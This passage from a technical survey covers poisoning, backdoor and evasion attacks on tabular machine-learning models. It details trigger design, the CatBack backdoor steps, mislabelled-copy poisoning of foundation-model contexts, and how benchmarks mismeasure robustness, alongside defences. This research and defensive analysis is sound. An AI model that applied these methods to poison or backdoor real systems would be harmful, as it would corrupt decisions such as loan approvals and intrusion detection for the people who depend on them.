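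Guedes-Ayala and colleagues did not test their attack against TRIM or any other defence. TRIM might remove many of the poison records, because their labels are all 0 or 1 and the attack's category step favours large residuals. The exactly-one constraints ensure that each feature is validly encoded, but not that the features are consistent with each other. Choosing the highest-weighted category of every feature could, for example, produce a record of a house with no garage but a finished garage interior.

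### An upper limit on the damage

The attacks so far give only a lower bound on the possible damage. An exact solver searches for stronger attacks while lowering an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. If the best attack's damage equals the upper bound, that attack is optimal.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, rewrite the problem to make that upper bound tighter. Logistic regression is difficult for a solver because its predicted probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, which is neither convex nor concave. They replace the curve with an inequality that holds for every number *θ* and every *α* between 0 and 1:

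$$\log(1 + e^{\theta}) + \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) - \alpha\theta \;\ge\; 0$$

The left side is zero only when *α* is the value of the S-shaped curve at *θ*. Requiring it to be zero for every training record enforces the correct probabilities without writing the curve into the problem. After a further change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two bounded variables, which solvers can handle with standard methods.

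On eight datasets, attacks found by local optimization made predictions worse in most cases. Within the same time limit, the new formulation gave substantially tighter upper bounds than the direct one, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was optimal. All its features are continuous, with values between 0 and 1. Adding exactly-one constraints would bring back the combinations that Gurobi could not handle.

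### Neural networks on mixed tables

Little work optimizes poison records against neural networks on tables with both numeric and categorical features. One reason is that the gradient derivation assumes the training problem has a single solution. A neural network can reach many different parameters depending on its random initialization, and its Hessian is usually too large to invert.

Researchers approximate the gradient instead. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), back-gradient descent made this possible for neural networks in 2017 without solving the training problem exactly. MetaPoison later extended the approach to larger models, and Witches' Brew added gradient alignment, which selects poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's objective. Most of this work concerns images. For example, *Efficient Bilevel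 Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests a faster approximation of the two-level gradient by poisoning models trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked deep networks for regression, and believe they were the first to study optimal poisoning of this general kind in that setting, but their formulation treats the features as real numbers.

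Poisoning research on tabular data has concentrated on more specific goals than degrading a model overall. Tajalli and colleagues study backdoors, and *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers attacks on chosen records.

The closest match to a TabPGD-style attack on training records is a data-protection method in *UTOPIA* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *TabAttackBench*). It is meant to let owners publish a table that nobody can use to train an accurate model. The method changes the features of every training record but keeps the labels. Each numeric value can change by at most 0.03 and is clipped to its domain. For categories, the method uses the greedy accumulation of gradients from Ben-Tov and colleagues.

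UTOPIA does not differentiate through training. It first trains a surrogate on the clean data and keeps that model fixed, so its gradients are evasion gradients applied to training records. It makes them useful for poisoning by pushing two groups of features in opposite directions:

1. Find pairs of numeric features with a correlation above 0.5.
2. Put the feature with the larger average gradient in one group and the other feature in a second group.
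3. Change the first group to raise the surrogate's loss, which hides the real pattern.
4. Change the second group to lower the loss, which plants an artificial pattern that predicts the label.

A new model learns the artificial pattern because it is easy and reliable in the published table. Clean records don't contain it, so the model fails on them.

The table shows the accuracy of four kinds of neural network on clean test records from the three datasets with categorical features. Each range covers all four networks.

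| Dataset | Numeric features | Categorical features | Classes | Trained on clean data | Trained on UTOPIA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 16 | 4 | 2 | 90–95% | 42–61% |
| Employee | 3 | 5 | 2 | 82–85% | 44–49% |
| Obesity levels | 8 | 8 | 7 | 86–96% | 14–18% |

Random guessing among seven classes would be right 14% of the time, so the obesity data became almost useless for training. The altered data also harmed models other than the surrogate. Ten other types, including the tree-based XGBoost, had accuracies between 20% and 35% after training on it.

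It is unclear how much the categorical changes contributed. The other five datasets have no categorical features, and the researchers tested the effect of removing individual parts of the method on only two of those five. UTOPIA also forms its two groups from pairs of numeric features, so if its description is taken literally, a categorical feature belongs to neither group and has no gradient to accumulate. The validity check covers numeric ranges and lists of categories but doesn't require whole numbers, so the published table could contain fractional counts.

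The theoretical guarantee is similarly narrow. It applies to a linear classifier and assumes that the real and artificial patterns are perpendicular in the data. But the method deliberately plants the artificial pattern in features that correlate with the important ones.

The researchers tested seven countermeasures, including adding noise, hiding features and rounding values more coarsely. Mixup, which trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of records, gave the highest accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and network. On Churn, it raised the accuracy of an ordinary neural network from 61% to 72%, compared with 92% on clean data.

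None of the seven countermeasures removes suspicious records. UTOPIA poisons every record, so a filter like TRIM, which needs a majority of clean records, could not work here. For the same reason, these results don't show what an attacker could achieve by controlling only 3% of a table.

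## Targeted poisoning with triggers and mislabelled copies

Unlike an availability attacker, a targeted attacker usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary records, so that nobody notices the few changed predictions. If poisoning changes one loan applicant's prediction from rejection to approval and leaves the predictions for the other 999 test records unchanged, accuracy changes by only 0.1 percentage points.

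Researchers therefore measure these attacks by success rate and clean accuracy. The success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen records that receive the label the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered records. The attacks in this section don't need two-level optimization, because the model learns the desired behaviour through ordinary training on labelled examples that the attacker supplies.

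### When a trigger is a valid record

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) defines a backdoor's trigger as a set of features and the values assigned to them:

$$T = \{(f_1, v_1), (f_2, v_2), \dots, (f_k, v_k)\}$$

The poisoned records usually carry the target label, which is the prediction the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The table shows three triggers for the clerk from the Adult dataset.

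| Trigger | Valid? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of 108.8 | No, the maximum is 99 | A range check |
| Weekly hours of 99 | Yes, but rare | A search for extreme values |
| Education code 16, occupation Handlers-cleaners, 20 hours a week | Yes, and no single value is extreme | A search for rare combinations |

An out-of-range trigger doesn't work for a categorical feature. If the data has fourteen occupations, a fifteenth is invalid, and a one-hot vector with two active categories fails a basic validity check. An attacker can still combine valid categories in an unusual way, such as a cleaner with a doctorate. In the full Adult dataset, the attacker would also have to change the name of the degree to match.

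The combination has to be rare for the backdoor to work reliably. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger in 300 records labelled "over $50,000". If no other record has those values, every training example with them has that label. If 700 clean records also have them, and 500 of those people earn less, half of the 1,000 examples have the opposite label. If the model learned the backdoor anyway, it would misclassify many of those 500 people, which would lower clean accuracy.

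### Backdoors in tabular transformers

Backdoor attacks on models that take a list of features began in security research. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reported high misclassification rates after an attacker poisoned 1% of a training set without controlling the labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues conducted what they believe was the first comprehensive study of backdoors in neural networks for tabular data. They attacked TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer on data about forest cover, particle physics, loans and astronomical objects. Their attacker could see the training data but not the model.

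The simplest trigger was one numeric feature set to a value 10% of its range above the maximum. With 3% of the training records poisoned, the success rate was close to 100% whichever feature the attacker used, with one exception. At lower poisoning rates, a poor choice of feature could require at least twenty times as many poisoned records. Important features made better triggers in an artificial dataset where all features had similar distributions, but the real datasets showed no consistent pattern. Features with most of their values in a narrow band tended to work better than those with evenly spread values.

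To make the attack less conspicuous, Pleiter and colleagues set the three most important features to values within each feature's range. Minimum values worked best, with success close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.4% or less in all but one case. Means worked worst and can be invalid, since the mean of a whole-number column is usually a fraction. The researchers chose each feature's mode, or most common value, because it attracts less attention, though this required poisoning up to 3% of the records.

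They also checked that no clean record had all three modes. That is plausible for columns with many distinct values, where even the most common value may be rare, but many tables would fail this check. In Adult, for instance, a 40-hour week and a capital gain of 0 are both modes, and thousands of people have both.

In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the trigger only to records that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. This reached a success rate above 90% in most experiments but needed more poisoned records than mislabelling did. On the forest data, TabNet learned the backdoor from 37 mislabelled records but needed 121 correctly labelled ones. The attack did not reach a satisfactory success rate on SAINT when there were more than two classes. Despite their correct labels, the poisoned records were still invalid, because this experiment used the out-of-range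 trigger.

On the physics data, the three modes alone made an unpoisoned model predict the target class in most cases, so a triggered record that receives the target label there doesn't show that the model learned a backdoor. To separate the effects, an evaluator needs to test the same triggered records on a model trained without poison.

Spectral Signatures worked best among the defences, separating poisoned from clean records in most of the tests. It finds the direction in which the network's internal activations vary most and flags records that lie far along it. The researchers then took the modes from the target class instead of the whole dataset, so that triggered records would resemble that class, and the defence mostly failed.

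Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons with low activations and then retrains the model briefly on clean data, reduced the attack's success rate on the forest data from 99.7% to 4.2%. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2% after pruning, then recovered to 92.1% after retraining. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell when to stop pruning.

### CatBack's shared perturbation

Pleiter's triggers used only numeric features. CatBack, the attack by Tajalli and colleagues, also covers categories by giving each one a numeric code based on its frequency. If a category occurs *c* times and the most common one occurs *c*_max times, its code is

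$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

The most common category gets 0 and rare ones get values near 1. Categories with equal counts would share a code, so CatBack separates them by adding an offset much smaller than the smallest gap between the existing codes. The table shows what happens to a four-category example from the paper if the attack adds 0.4 to every record's code.

| Category | Records | Code | Code after adding 0.4 and clipping | New category |
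|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.400 | C |
| B | 50 | 0.010 | 0.410 | C |
| C | 30 | 0.408 | 0.612 | D |
| D | 20 | 0.612 | 0.612 | D |

CatBack applies the same perturbation to every record, but the resulting category depends on the record's original category. A defender therefore has no fixed trigger value to search for. Like integer codes, CatBack's codes impose an artificial order on the categories, in this case from common to rare.

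The full attack has six steps:

1. Convert the categories to codes and train a model on the converted table.
2. Take the records outside the target class, and keep the share *μ* of them to which the model assigns the highest target probabilities.
3. Start with a perturbation *δ* of zero and use gradient descent to find one *δ* that moves all these records towards the target class.
4. Add *δ* to a randomly chosen share of the whole table, clip every value to its column's observed range, and change the labels to the target.
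5. Round each code to the nearest valid one and convert it back to a category.
6. Release the table for someone else to train on, with whatever encoding they prefer.

The third step minimizes the average over the selected records of

$$-\log f_t(\hat{x}) + \beta\,\lVert \hat{x} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{x} - m \rVert_2^2$$

where *x̂* is the altered record, *f*_t the model's probability for the target class and *m* a vector with the mode of every feature. The first term makes the attack effective, and the other two keep altered records close to common values. *β* and *λ* were both 0.1 in the experiments.

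Tajalli and colleagues write that the L1 term leaves some features unchanged, but this doesn't follow, because the term penalizes distance from the mode rather than from the original record. Ignoring clipping, the shift that minimizes the L1 term for one feature is the mode minus the median of the selected records. This shift is zero only if the mode and median are equal, as they are when more than half of the records share one category. For other features, a change can reduce the penalty even when it doesn't help to reach the target class.

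Clipping and reversion keep numbers in range and ensure that every category exists, but for this to work, the rounding must be applied to the altered record. The paper's pseudocode instead rounds the perturbation *δ*, and adding two valid codes doesn't always give another valid code. For example, 0.010 plus 0.408 is 0.418, which isn't any category's code. The method also doesn't round whole-number features, so it could produce an age of 39.4, and it doesn't check rules that relate one column to another.

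A more serious doubt concerns the forest data, where CatBack counts 44 categorical features, but these are the one-hot columns for four wilderness areas and 40 soil types. If the attack treats them as separate features, as the count suggests, a triggered record could have several soil types at once, or none.

### CatBack's results and the defences

The experiments used Adult, a bank's marketing data, the forest data, card fraud and particle physics. The next table shows success rates in per cent on the two datasets where the attacks differed most, with 2% of the training records poisoned. The researchers adapted BadNets, an image attack, by writing random in-range values into about 8% of the features. The in-bounds attack comes from Pleiter's group.

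| Dataset | Attack | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | BadNets | 86.8 | 87.8 | 53.0 | 100.0 |
| Adult | In-bounds | 15.2 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Adult | CatBack | 99.6 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Bank | BadNets | 96.0 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 99.7 |
| Bank | In-bounds | 28.8 | 78.1 | 24.2 | 99.3 |
| Bank | CatBack | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 97.3 |

On the other three datasets, all three attacks succeeded on more than 93% of records, and clean accuracy barely changed in most cases. CatBack computed the trigger for XGBoost using TabNet, and it transferred well. But a trigger made of random values worked slightly better on XGBoost than the optimized one.

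The comparison also doesn't hold trigger size constant. CatBack may change any of Adult's 12 features, the in-bounds attack changes three, and a trigger covering 8% of the features changes about one. Some of CatBack's advantage may come from changing more of the record.

It is also unclear how much of the attack's success depends on the poison. CatBack optimizes *δ* to fool a model trained on clean data, so adding it to a record is already an evasion attack. Tajalli and colleagues compare clean accuracy before and after poisoning but don't report how often the perturbation fools an unpoisoned model. One of their defence experiments suggests that the poison matters. After Fine-Pruning, an FT-Transformer for card fraud gave the target label to only 0.15% of triggered records, so the perturbation alone wasn't enough to fool that model.

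An attacker with access to only 10% of the data still succeeded on 88 to 95% of Adult records and more than 99% of those in the three larger datasets. On the bank data, the rate fell to 52 to 83%. The team also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models automatically. The attack succeeded there 97 to 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

The defences had mixed results:

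- Spectral Signatures failed to remove the poison in over three quarters of cases, even though the researchers told it the poisoning rate. It did find most of the poison in the bank data.
- Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that unusually small changes can reach, gave none of the poisoned models a score above its alarm threshold. Beatrix, which compares correlations between activations, also missed every attack.
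- Fine-Pruning cut the success rate to about 25% or less in three of ten cases, all on FT-Transformer. On SAINT it never fell below 65%.
- Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, flagged 520 records in Adult, and not one of the 520 poisoned records was among them.

DBSCAN, which detects records outside dense clusters, flagged 18% of the poisoned Adult records but 56% of the clean ones. This would be expected if the penalty pulled poisoned records towards common values. On the forest data, DBSCAN flagged more of the poisoned records (23%) than the clean ones (14%).

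Retraining after a simulated change in the data reduced the attack's success rate against TabNet to 19% on Adult and 24% on the forest data, but the rate against SAINT stayed above 91%. Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining as a partial remedy. They also note that the field has no accepted measure of how noticeable a trigger is in a table. They think such a measure would have to consider both how similar individual values are and whether the trigger preserves the relations between columns.

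### Triggers in a foundation model's context

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a tabular foundation model without retraining it, because the model takes labelled records (its context) as input each time it makes a prediction. Nassiri and colleagues planted triggers in contexts of 2,000 network connections, half benign and half malicious. They set selected features to 10 standard deviations above the mean and labelled the altered records benign. They then added the same trigger to malicious connections that the model had to classify.

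With ten triggered records in the context, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of the triggered malicious connections in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset as benign and TabICL 99.7%, averaged over five trials. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household devices, the rates were 100% and 99.7%, respectively. With 2% of the CIC-IDS2017 context poisoned, both models reached 100%. Even with 20% poisoned, clean accuracy was above 99.8%. The position of the trigger among the columns made little difference, with success rates of at least 91.7% on CIC-IDS2017 and 96.7% on N-BaIoT.

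Whether a value 10 standard deviations from the mean is valid depends on the feature. In Adult, it would mean a working week of about 164 hours, which is impossible, or a capital gain of about $75,600, which is within the domain. Counts and durations in network traffic can also include a few very large values, so some of these triggers might pass a range check. A check for extreme values would probably flag ten identical extreme values.

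The team also tested weaker triggers that added between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations to the selected features, but did not report separate success rates for them. The published figures therefore show that a conspicuous trigger works, but not how subtle a trigger can be and still work.

The attack's success rate against XGBoost was zero throughout, but the researchers trained XGBoost on clean data. The trigger alone didn't work on XGBoost, which indicates that the poisoned context caused the errors. The result doesn't show that XGBoost is safer, because Pleiter's and Tajalli's groups both planted backdoors in it by poisoning its training data.

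Wrong labels without a trigger had much less effect. When the team relabelled malicious connections as benign at a poisoning rate of 20%, accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was still 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and fell to 88.2% for TabICL. Other studies found similar resistance. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's performance on artificial data stayed high as the share of mislabelled records grew. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, flipping the labels of the records with the smallest average distance to all the others lowered three models' accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points.

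The most restricted attacker in the experiments by Nassiri and colleagues could neither alter nor invent a record, only choose which genuine, correctly labelled ones entered the context. For each record *xᵢ*, this attacker computed the distance to the nearest record with a different label,

$$d_i = \min_{j:\,y_j \ne y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

and filled up to 20% of the context with the records for which *dᵢ* was smallest, hoping to blur the boundary between the classes. There was no systematic loss of accuracy on either dataset, even on the tenth of test records closest to the other class.

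The researchers stress that this result doesn't show context selection is harmless in general. All the models scored above 99% on both datasets, so there were few borderline cases to exploit. The attack also measured distances before standardizing the features. Columns with large values, such as durations in microseconds, would dominate the ranking, and the selected records may not have been close to the boundary as the model represents it.

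### One copy with the wrong label

A trigger lets an attacker control the prediction for any record that carries it, but an attacker who cares about only one record can use a simpler method. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Adem Alparslan copied the target record exactly, gave the copy the wrong label and put it in the context in place of a random record. This attack requires the target's feature values and write access to the data behind the context, but no knowledge of the model.

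The experiment used 30 two-class numeric datasets, with contexts of at most 2,400 records. It compared TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 with three models that Alparslan trained from scratch on each poisoned context. The table gives the share of originally correct predictions that flipped.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
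| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

To find out whether the copy or its label caused the flips, Alparslan repeated the experiments with correctly labelled copies. Only one correct prediction flipped across all models, datasets and numbers of copies. A single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's original errors and 84% of TabPFN's.

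The effect also stayed local, as the average AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks one class above the other) on the other test records changed by at most 0.001. In *A Mechanistic Study*, a mislabelled record at the centre of a class reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A single wrong label affects the prediction for an identical record far more than it affects overall performance.

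The averages combine very different results across datasets. One copy flipped every prediction for both foundation models on a dataset of brain recordings and none on a dataset of pulsars. Alparslan selected datasets on which both foundation models performed well, so the percentages don't estimate how often the attack would work on tables in general.

The random forest's result follows almost directly from how it works. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which includes any given record about 63% of the time. A tree whose sample includes the copy keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class, so the identical target record ends up in a leaf with the wrong label. About 63% of the trees therefore vote for the wrong class, which is a majority. The 16 targets that one copy failed to flip all had a genuine duplicate with the correct label. Logistic regression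 resists the attack because one record among hundreds or thousands hardly changes its weights.

TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote over the labels in its context. When a single mislabelled copy flipped a prediction, it had 31% of the weight on average. The weight on genuine records of the wrong class also rose, from 11% before the attack to 45%, so the copy and these records together outweighed the true class. With three copies, the copies alone had 72% of the weight.

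TabICL has no such vote to measure. Its internal representation of the target turned towards the average of the wrong class, while the class averages hardly moved. Alparslan measured these changes inside the models but did not intervene to test whether they caused the flips.

Genuine duplicates also protected foundation models. A single mislabelled copy never flipped the prediction for a target whose correctly labelled duplicate was already in the context. Alparslan argues from this that the models' predictions are sound inferences from forged evidence, because they follow the label, respond more strongly to more copies and take contrary evidence into account. A model that ignored an exact match with a known outcome would often perform worse on clean data, so the weakness is hard to remove through training.

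*TabPATE* (2026) exploits the same behaviour to attack privacy. As Alparslan describes the method, an attacker adds mislabelled copies of a record and counts how many are needed to flip the prediction. If more are needed than expected, the genuine record is probably in the context.

### Protecting the context

A mislabelled copy takes all its feature values from a real record. If that record satisfies the domain of every feature and every rule between columns, so does the copy. A copy of the clerk would still be 39 years old, work 40 hours a week and have the occupation Adm-clerical, but its label would be "over $50,000". That label is also plausible, since two people with the same recorded features can earn different amounts. Range checks, category checks and mined constraints are therefore no use against this attack. The same reasoning applies to tables with categorical features, although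 Alparslan's success rates come from numeric data only.

The system can detect exact copies by searching the context before each prediction for a record with the same features as the one it is about to classify. In the experiment, this search found every copy and needed no model or threshold. It also falsely flagged 2% of ordinary test records on average, mostly because three datasets had many genuine duplicates. The rates for those datasets were 9%, 19% and 29%. A mixed table with few categories and rounded numbers could have many more genuine duplicates.

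Flagging only duplicates with conflicting labels would halve the average to 1%, but it would miss most of the attacks because the copy is usually the only duplicate and has nothing to conflict with.

An attacker can also avoid the check by changing the copy's capital gain by one dollar. Alparslan did not test such near-copies, but a record this close to the target might well be almost as effective. A defender who searches for near-duplicates has to decide how similar two records must be to count as duplicates, which is as hard with mixed features as setting a perturbation limit. A duplicate check would also miss the triggered records of Nassiri and colleagues, which are different connections that share only a few planted values.

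Another possibility is to limit the influence of any one record. *TabPATE* replaces the real context with artificial records under differential privacy, a guarantee that restricts how much a single record can affect what the system releases. It reduced the success of privacy attacks to near chance while keeping the models useful. In principle, the same limit should weaken the effect of a single poisoned record, but the effects of several copies could still add up, and the published results cover only privacy.

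Because validation can miss an altered copy, Alparslan also recommends controlling who can write to the context. An employee who records loan outcomes could apply for a loan and add a copy of the application, marked "repaid", just before the model reads the table. Anyone who can write to that table can change the model's predictions, so only people who need to record cases should have write access. Software that collects records for the context should be restricted in the same way. Some systems retrieve only the most similar records, and an exact copy would always be among them.

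The risk is greatest with a live context, which the model reads from a table that people keep updating. The employee could delete the copy after receiving the approval, and nobody could then reproduce the decision from the application and the model alone. A frozen context, which is fixed once and reused, gives an operator time to inspect it and preserves the evidence, but any poison added before it is frozen stays in it for every prediction.

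For live data, Alparslan recommends logging the exact context used for each prediction and the source of its records. An investigator can use the log to find a deleted copy, and the risk of discovery may deter an insider, but logging doesn't stop the attack itself. Nassiri and colleagues also call for attention to the origin of context records and the quality of their labels.

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks on training data and input data. A context, the set of examples a model receives at prediction time, doesn't exactly fit the Act's definition of either. The model learns from these examples, as it does from training data, but they don't change its parameters. Alparslan leaves the classification to lawyers and argues that the safeguards should cover the context either way.

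All of these measures protect the labelled examples, so they do nothing against an attacker who edits only the record to be classified. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies this kind of attack.

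## How the attack, the model and the validity check change measured robustness

In November 2026, Silva and colleagues twice scored the same intrusion detector, a CatBoost tree model, for robustness to evasion on the same 1,000 records of network traffic. Its worst-case score was 13 out of 100 with one set of attacks and 73 with another.

### Invalid records distort a score in either direction

Two of the attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, need only the model's predicted labels. They start from a record that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original record while keeping the prediction wrong. The researchers ran both in their original form, designed for images, and again with a repair step that rounds integer features to whole numbers and keeps one active category per categorical feature. They also ran A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data.

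| Attack | Predictions changed | After distance adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, original | 68.8% | 0.10% |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |

If every changed prediction counts, HopSkipJump looks almost twice as effective without the repair, although most of the records it produced were impossible. The distance adjustment corrects this by giving a run less weight when its median distance from the original records exceeds a threshold *T*. Once the excess *x* is larger than *T*, the weight is

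$$\frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)}$$

For the original HopSkipJump, the distance was 147.22 and *T* was 4.03. The weight is therefore about 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%.

This creates the opposite error by making the model look too robust. The worst-case score is 100 minus the average of three percentages, each from the most effective attack: targeted success, changed predictions and relative loss of accuracy. For the valid attacks, these were 84.5, 89.2 and 88.6, so the score was 13. For the original attacks, the adjustment reduced the first two to almost zero but did not apply to the loss of accuracy, which was 81.1, so the score was 73. An evaluator who ran only the original attacks would miss that A2PM changed 89.2% of the model's predictions in 0.17 seconds. Silva and colleagues present the higher score as an example of how a user can misjudge a model.

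The results for the repaired attacks may also understate the danger, because the repair came only after the attack had finished. For Boundary Attack, 9.4% of predictions were still different after the repair. An attack that kept the records valid from the start might have changed more predictions.

### TabularBench and accuracy on a single class

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared more than 200 neural networks under one constrained attack, CAA, which combines the gradient attack CAPGD with the genetic search MOEVA. They used the four datasets from their earlier work (phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients) and added a malware dataset with 24,222 features. The datasets have between 7 and 360 rules linking their columns. They trained the same five architectures as before (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME), each with and without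 synthetic data, and with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data.

If an attack returns an invalid record, the benchmark puts the original back and counts it as correctly classified. Under this rule, an attack that ignores the constraints can look harmless. A TabTransformer trained normally on the loan data had an accuracy of 69.5% both before any attack and under an attack that ignored the constraints, but 7.9% under CAA.

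Accuracy here means recall, the share of records the model catches in the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that the lender should reject. A model can raise its recall by flagging more of everything, so the next table adds the false alarm rate on unaltered phishing data. This is the share of legitimate addresses that the model flags, calculated from the published overall accuracy and recall. All figures are percentages.

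| Model | Loans: robust accuracy, normal training | Loans: adversarial training | Phishing: robust accuracy, normal training | Phishing: adversarial training | Phishing: false alarms, normal training | Phishing: false alarms, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 8.9 | 56.7 | 6 | 8 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 10.8 | 56.2 | 6 | 9 |
| VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 | 7 | 8 |
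| STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 58.0 | 90.0 | 9 | 22 |
| TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 91.8 | 5 | 59 |

TabNet appears to be the most robust phishing detector after adversarial training, but it flags 59% of legitimate addresses. A model that flags nearly everything is hard to evade. On the botnet data, a VIME model trained with one kind of synthetic data labelled every connection as malicious, so its robust accuracy was 100% and its overall accuracy was 0.7%. Simonetto and colleagues left such collapsed models out of their main analysis, but TabNet's phishing model did not meet their definition of collapse.

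Adversarial training produced some real improvements. TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the loans rose from 7.9% to 70.3%, while the share of good loans it rejected rose only from about 38% to 45%. But after adversarial training, STG caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack, which contradicts the researchers' claim that adversarial training helped in all cases.

The synthetic data came from five generators and from Cutmix, which combines half the features of one real record with half of another from the same class. Without adversarial training, none of these six sources helped TabTransformer much on the loans, where its robust accuracy stayed between 4.8% and 10.1%. With adversarial training, VIME's robust accuracy on the loans rose from 10.4% to between 52.9% and 76.8%, depending on the source. RLN's fell from 63.0% with five of the six sources, to as low as 32.0%.

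VIME's best result came with synthetic data from CTGAN, the generator that Simonetto and colleagues rank first for performance on unaltered records. That ranking also depends on recall. VIME rejected 53% of good loans with CTGAN data and adversarial training, compared with 35% with adversarial training alone.

Every malware model kept a robust accuracy of at least 92%, but the benchmark's description of them as completely robust may be premature. A longer search broke an RLN that had seemed robust on the botnet data, and the malware data has 32 times as many features to search.

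### Applying the rules after the attack or during it

The 2024 benchmark attacked no tree models. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, published in August, included them and also varied the way the evaluation applied the rules. They tested an ordinary neural network with CAPGD and an L-infinity limit of 0.1 under four protocols:

- The attack ignores the rules.
- The attack ignores the rules, and a filter removes invalid records afterwards.
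- The attack repairs certain rules after every step.
- The attack repairs those rules and also leaves alone any feature that a real attacker could not change.

The table gives results for loans and two sets of card transactions, IEEE-CIS and the simulated Sparkov. PR-AUC measures how well a model ranks fraud or default above ordinary cases, and a random ranking scores about the share of fraud or default cases in the data. A valid flip is a changed prediction on a record that satisfies every rule. The figures are averages over three runs.

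| Protocol | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: valid flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid flips | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Sparkov: valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Rules ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| Filter afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| Repair at every step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
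| Repair and fixed features | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering out invalid records made the network look almost fully robust, but an attack that followed the validity rules found hundreds of times as many valid records that changed the prediction. Filtering measures how often one attack that ignores the rules happens to produce a valid record, so it cannot measure how often an attacker who follows them would succeed.

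Zeng and colleagues write that the filter discards invalid records before they calculate PR-AUC. But no altered IEEE-CIS record was valid, so there would have been no records left to rank. The filtered PR-AUC equals the PR-AUC without an attack, which suggests that the program replaced the invalid records with the originals, as TabularBench does.

The repair recalculates the loan installment from the amount, rate and term, and sets the largest entry of each one-hot feature to 1. Picking the largest entry can change a category only if the limit exceeds 0.5, so none of the valid flips involve a new category. The repair sets the installment after the attack has checked the budget, so the installment may change by more than the limit.

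### Which features the attacker can change

Fixing features had opposite effects on the two real datasets. On the loans, 2,071 of about 2,830 flips (73.2%) were valid. With some features fixed, the total was almost the same, but every flip was valid. Fixing credit-bureau data probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair did not cover, such as the requirement that open accounts not exceed total accounts. The attack still had plenty to change because the network also relied on features that borrowers fill in themselves.

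On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips before any features are fixed and four afterwards. A fraudster could not change most of the features the attack had used. The measured robustness of this network therefore depends largely on which features are fixed. Under the same rules, the same model would be much less robust against a bank employee with write access to internal risk scores than against a customer.

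TabularBench prevents the attack from changing 19 loan features that the lender controls, and on the botnet data it lets the attack change 432 of 756 features. Comparing robustness across datasets or studies requires knowing which features the attack can change, as well as the perturbation limit.

### Attacking trees without a gradient

Suppose a tree ensemble adds 0.4 to its score for "over $50,000" when weekly hours exceed 42.5, and another 0.3 when they exceed 45.5. For the clerk with a 40-hour week, an increase to 40.1 or 41 hours does not change the score. The slope of the score with respect to hours is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined. A gradient attack multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, which is zero here, so it returns the record unchanged.

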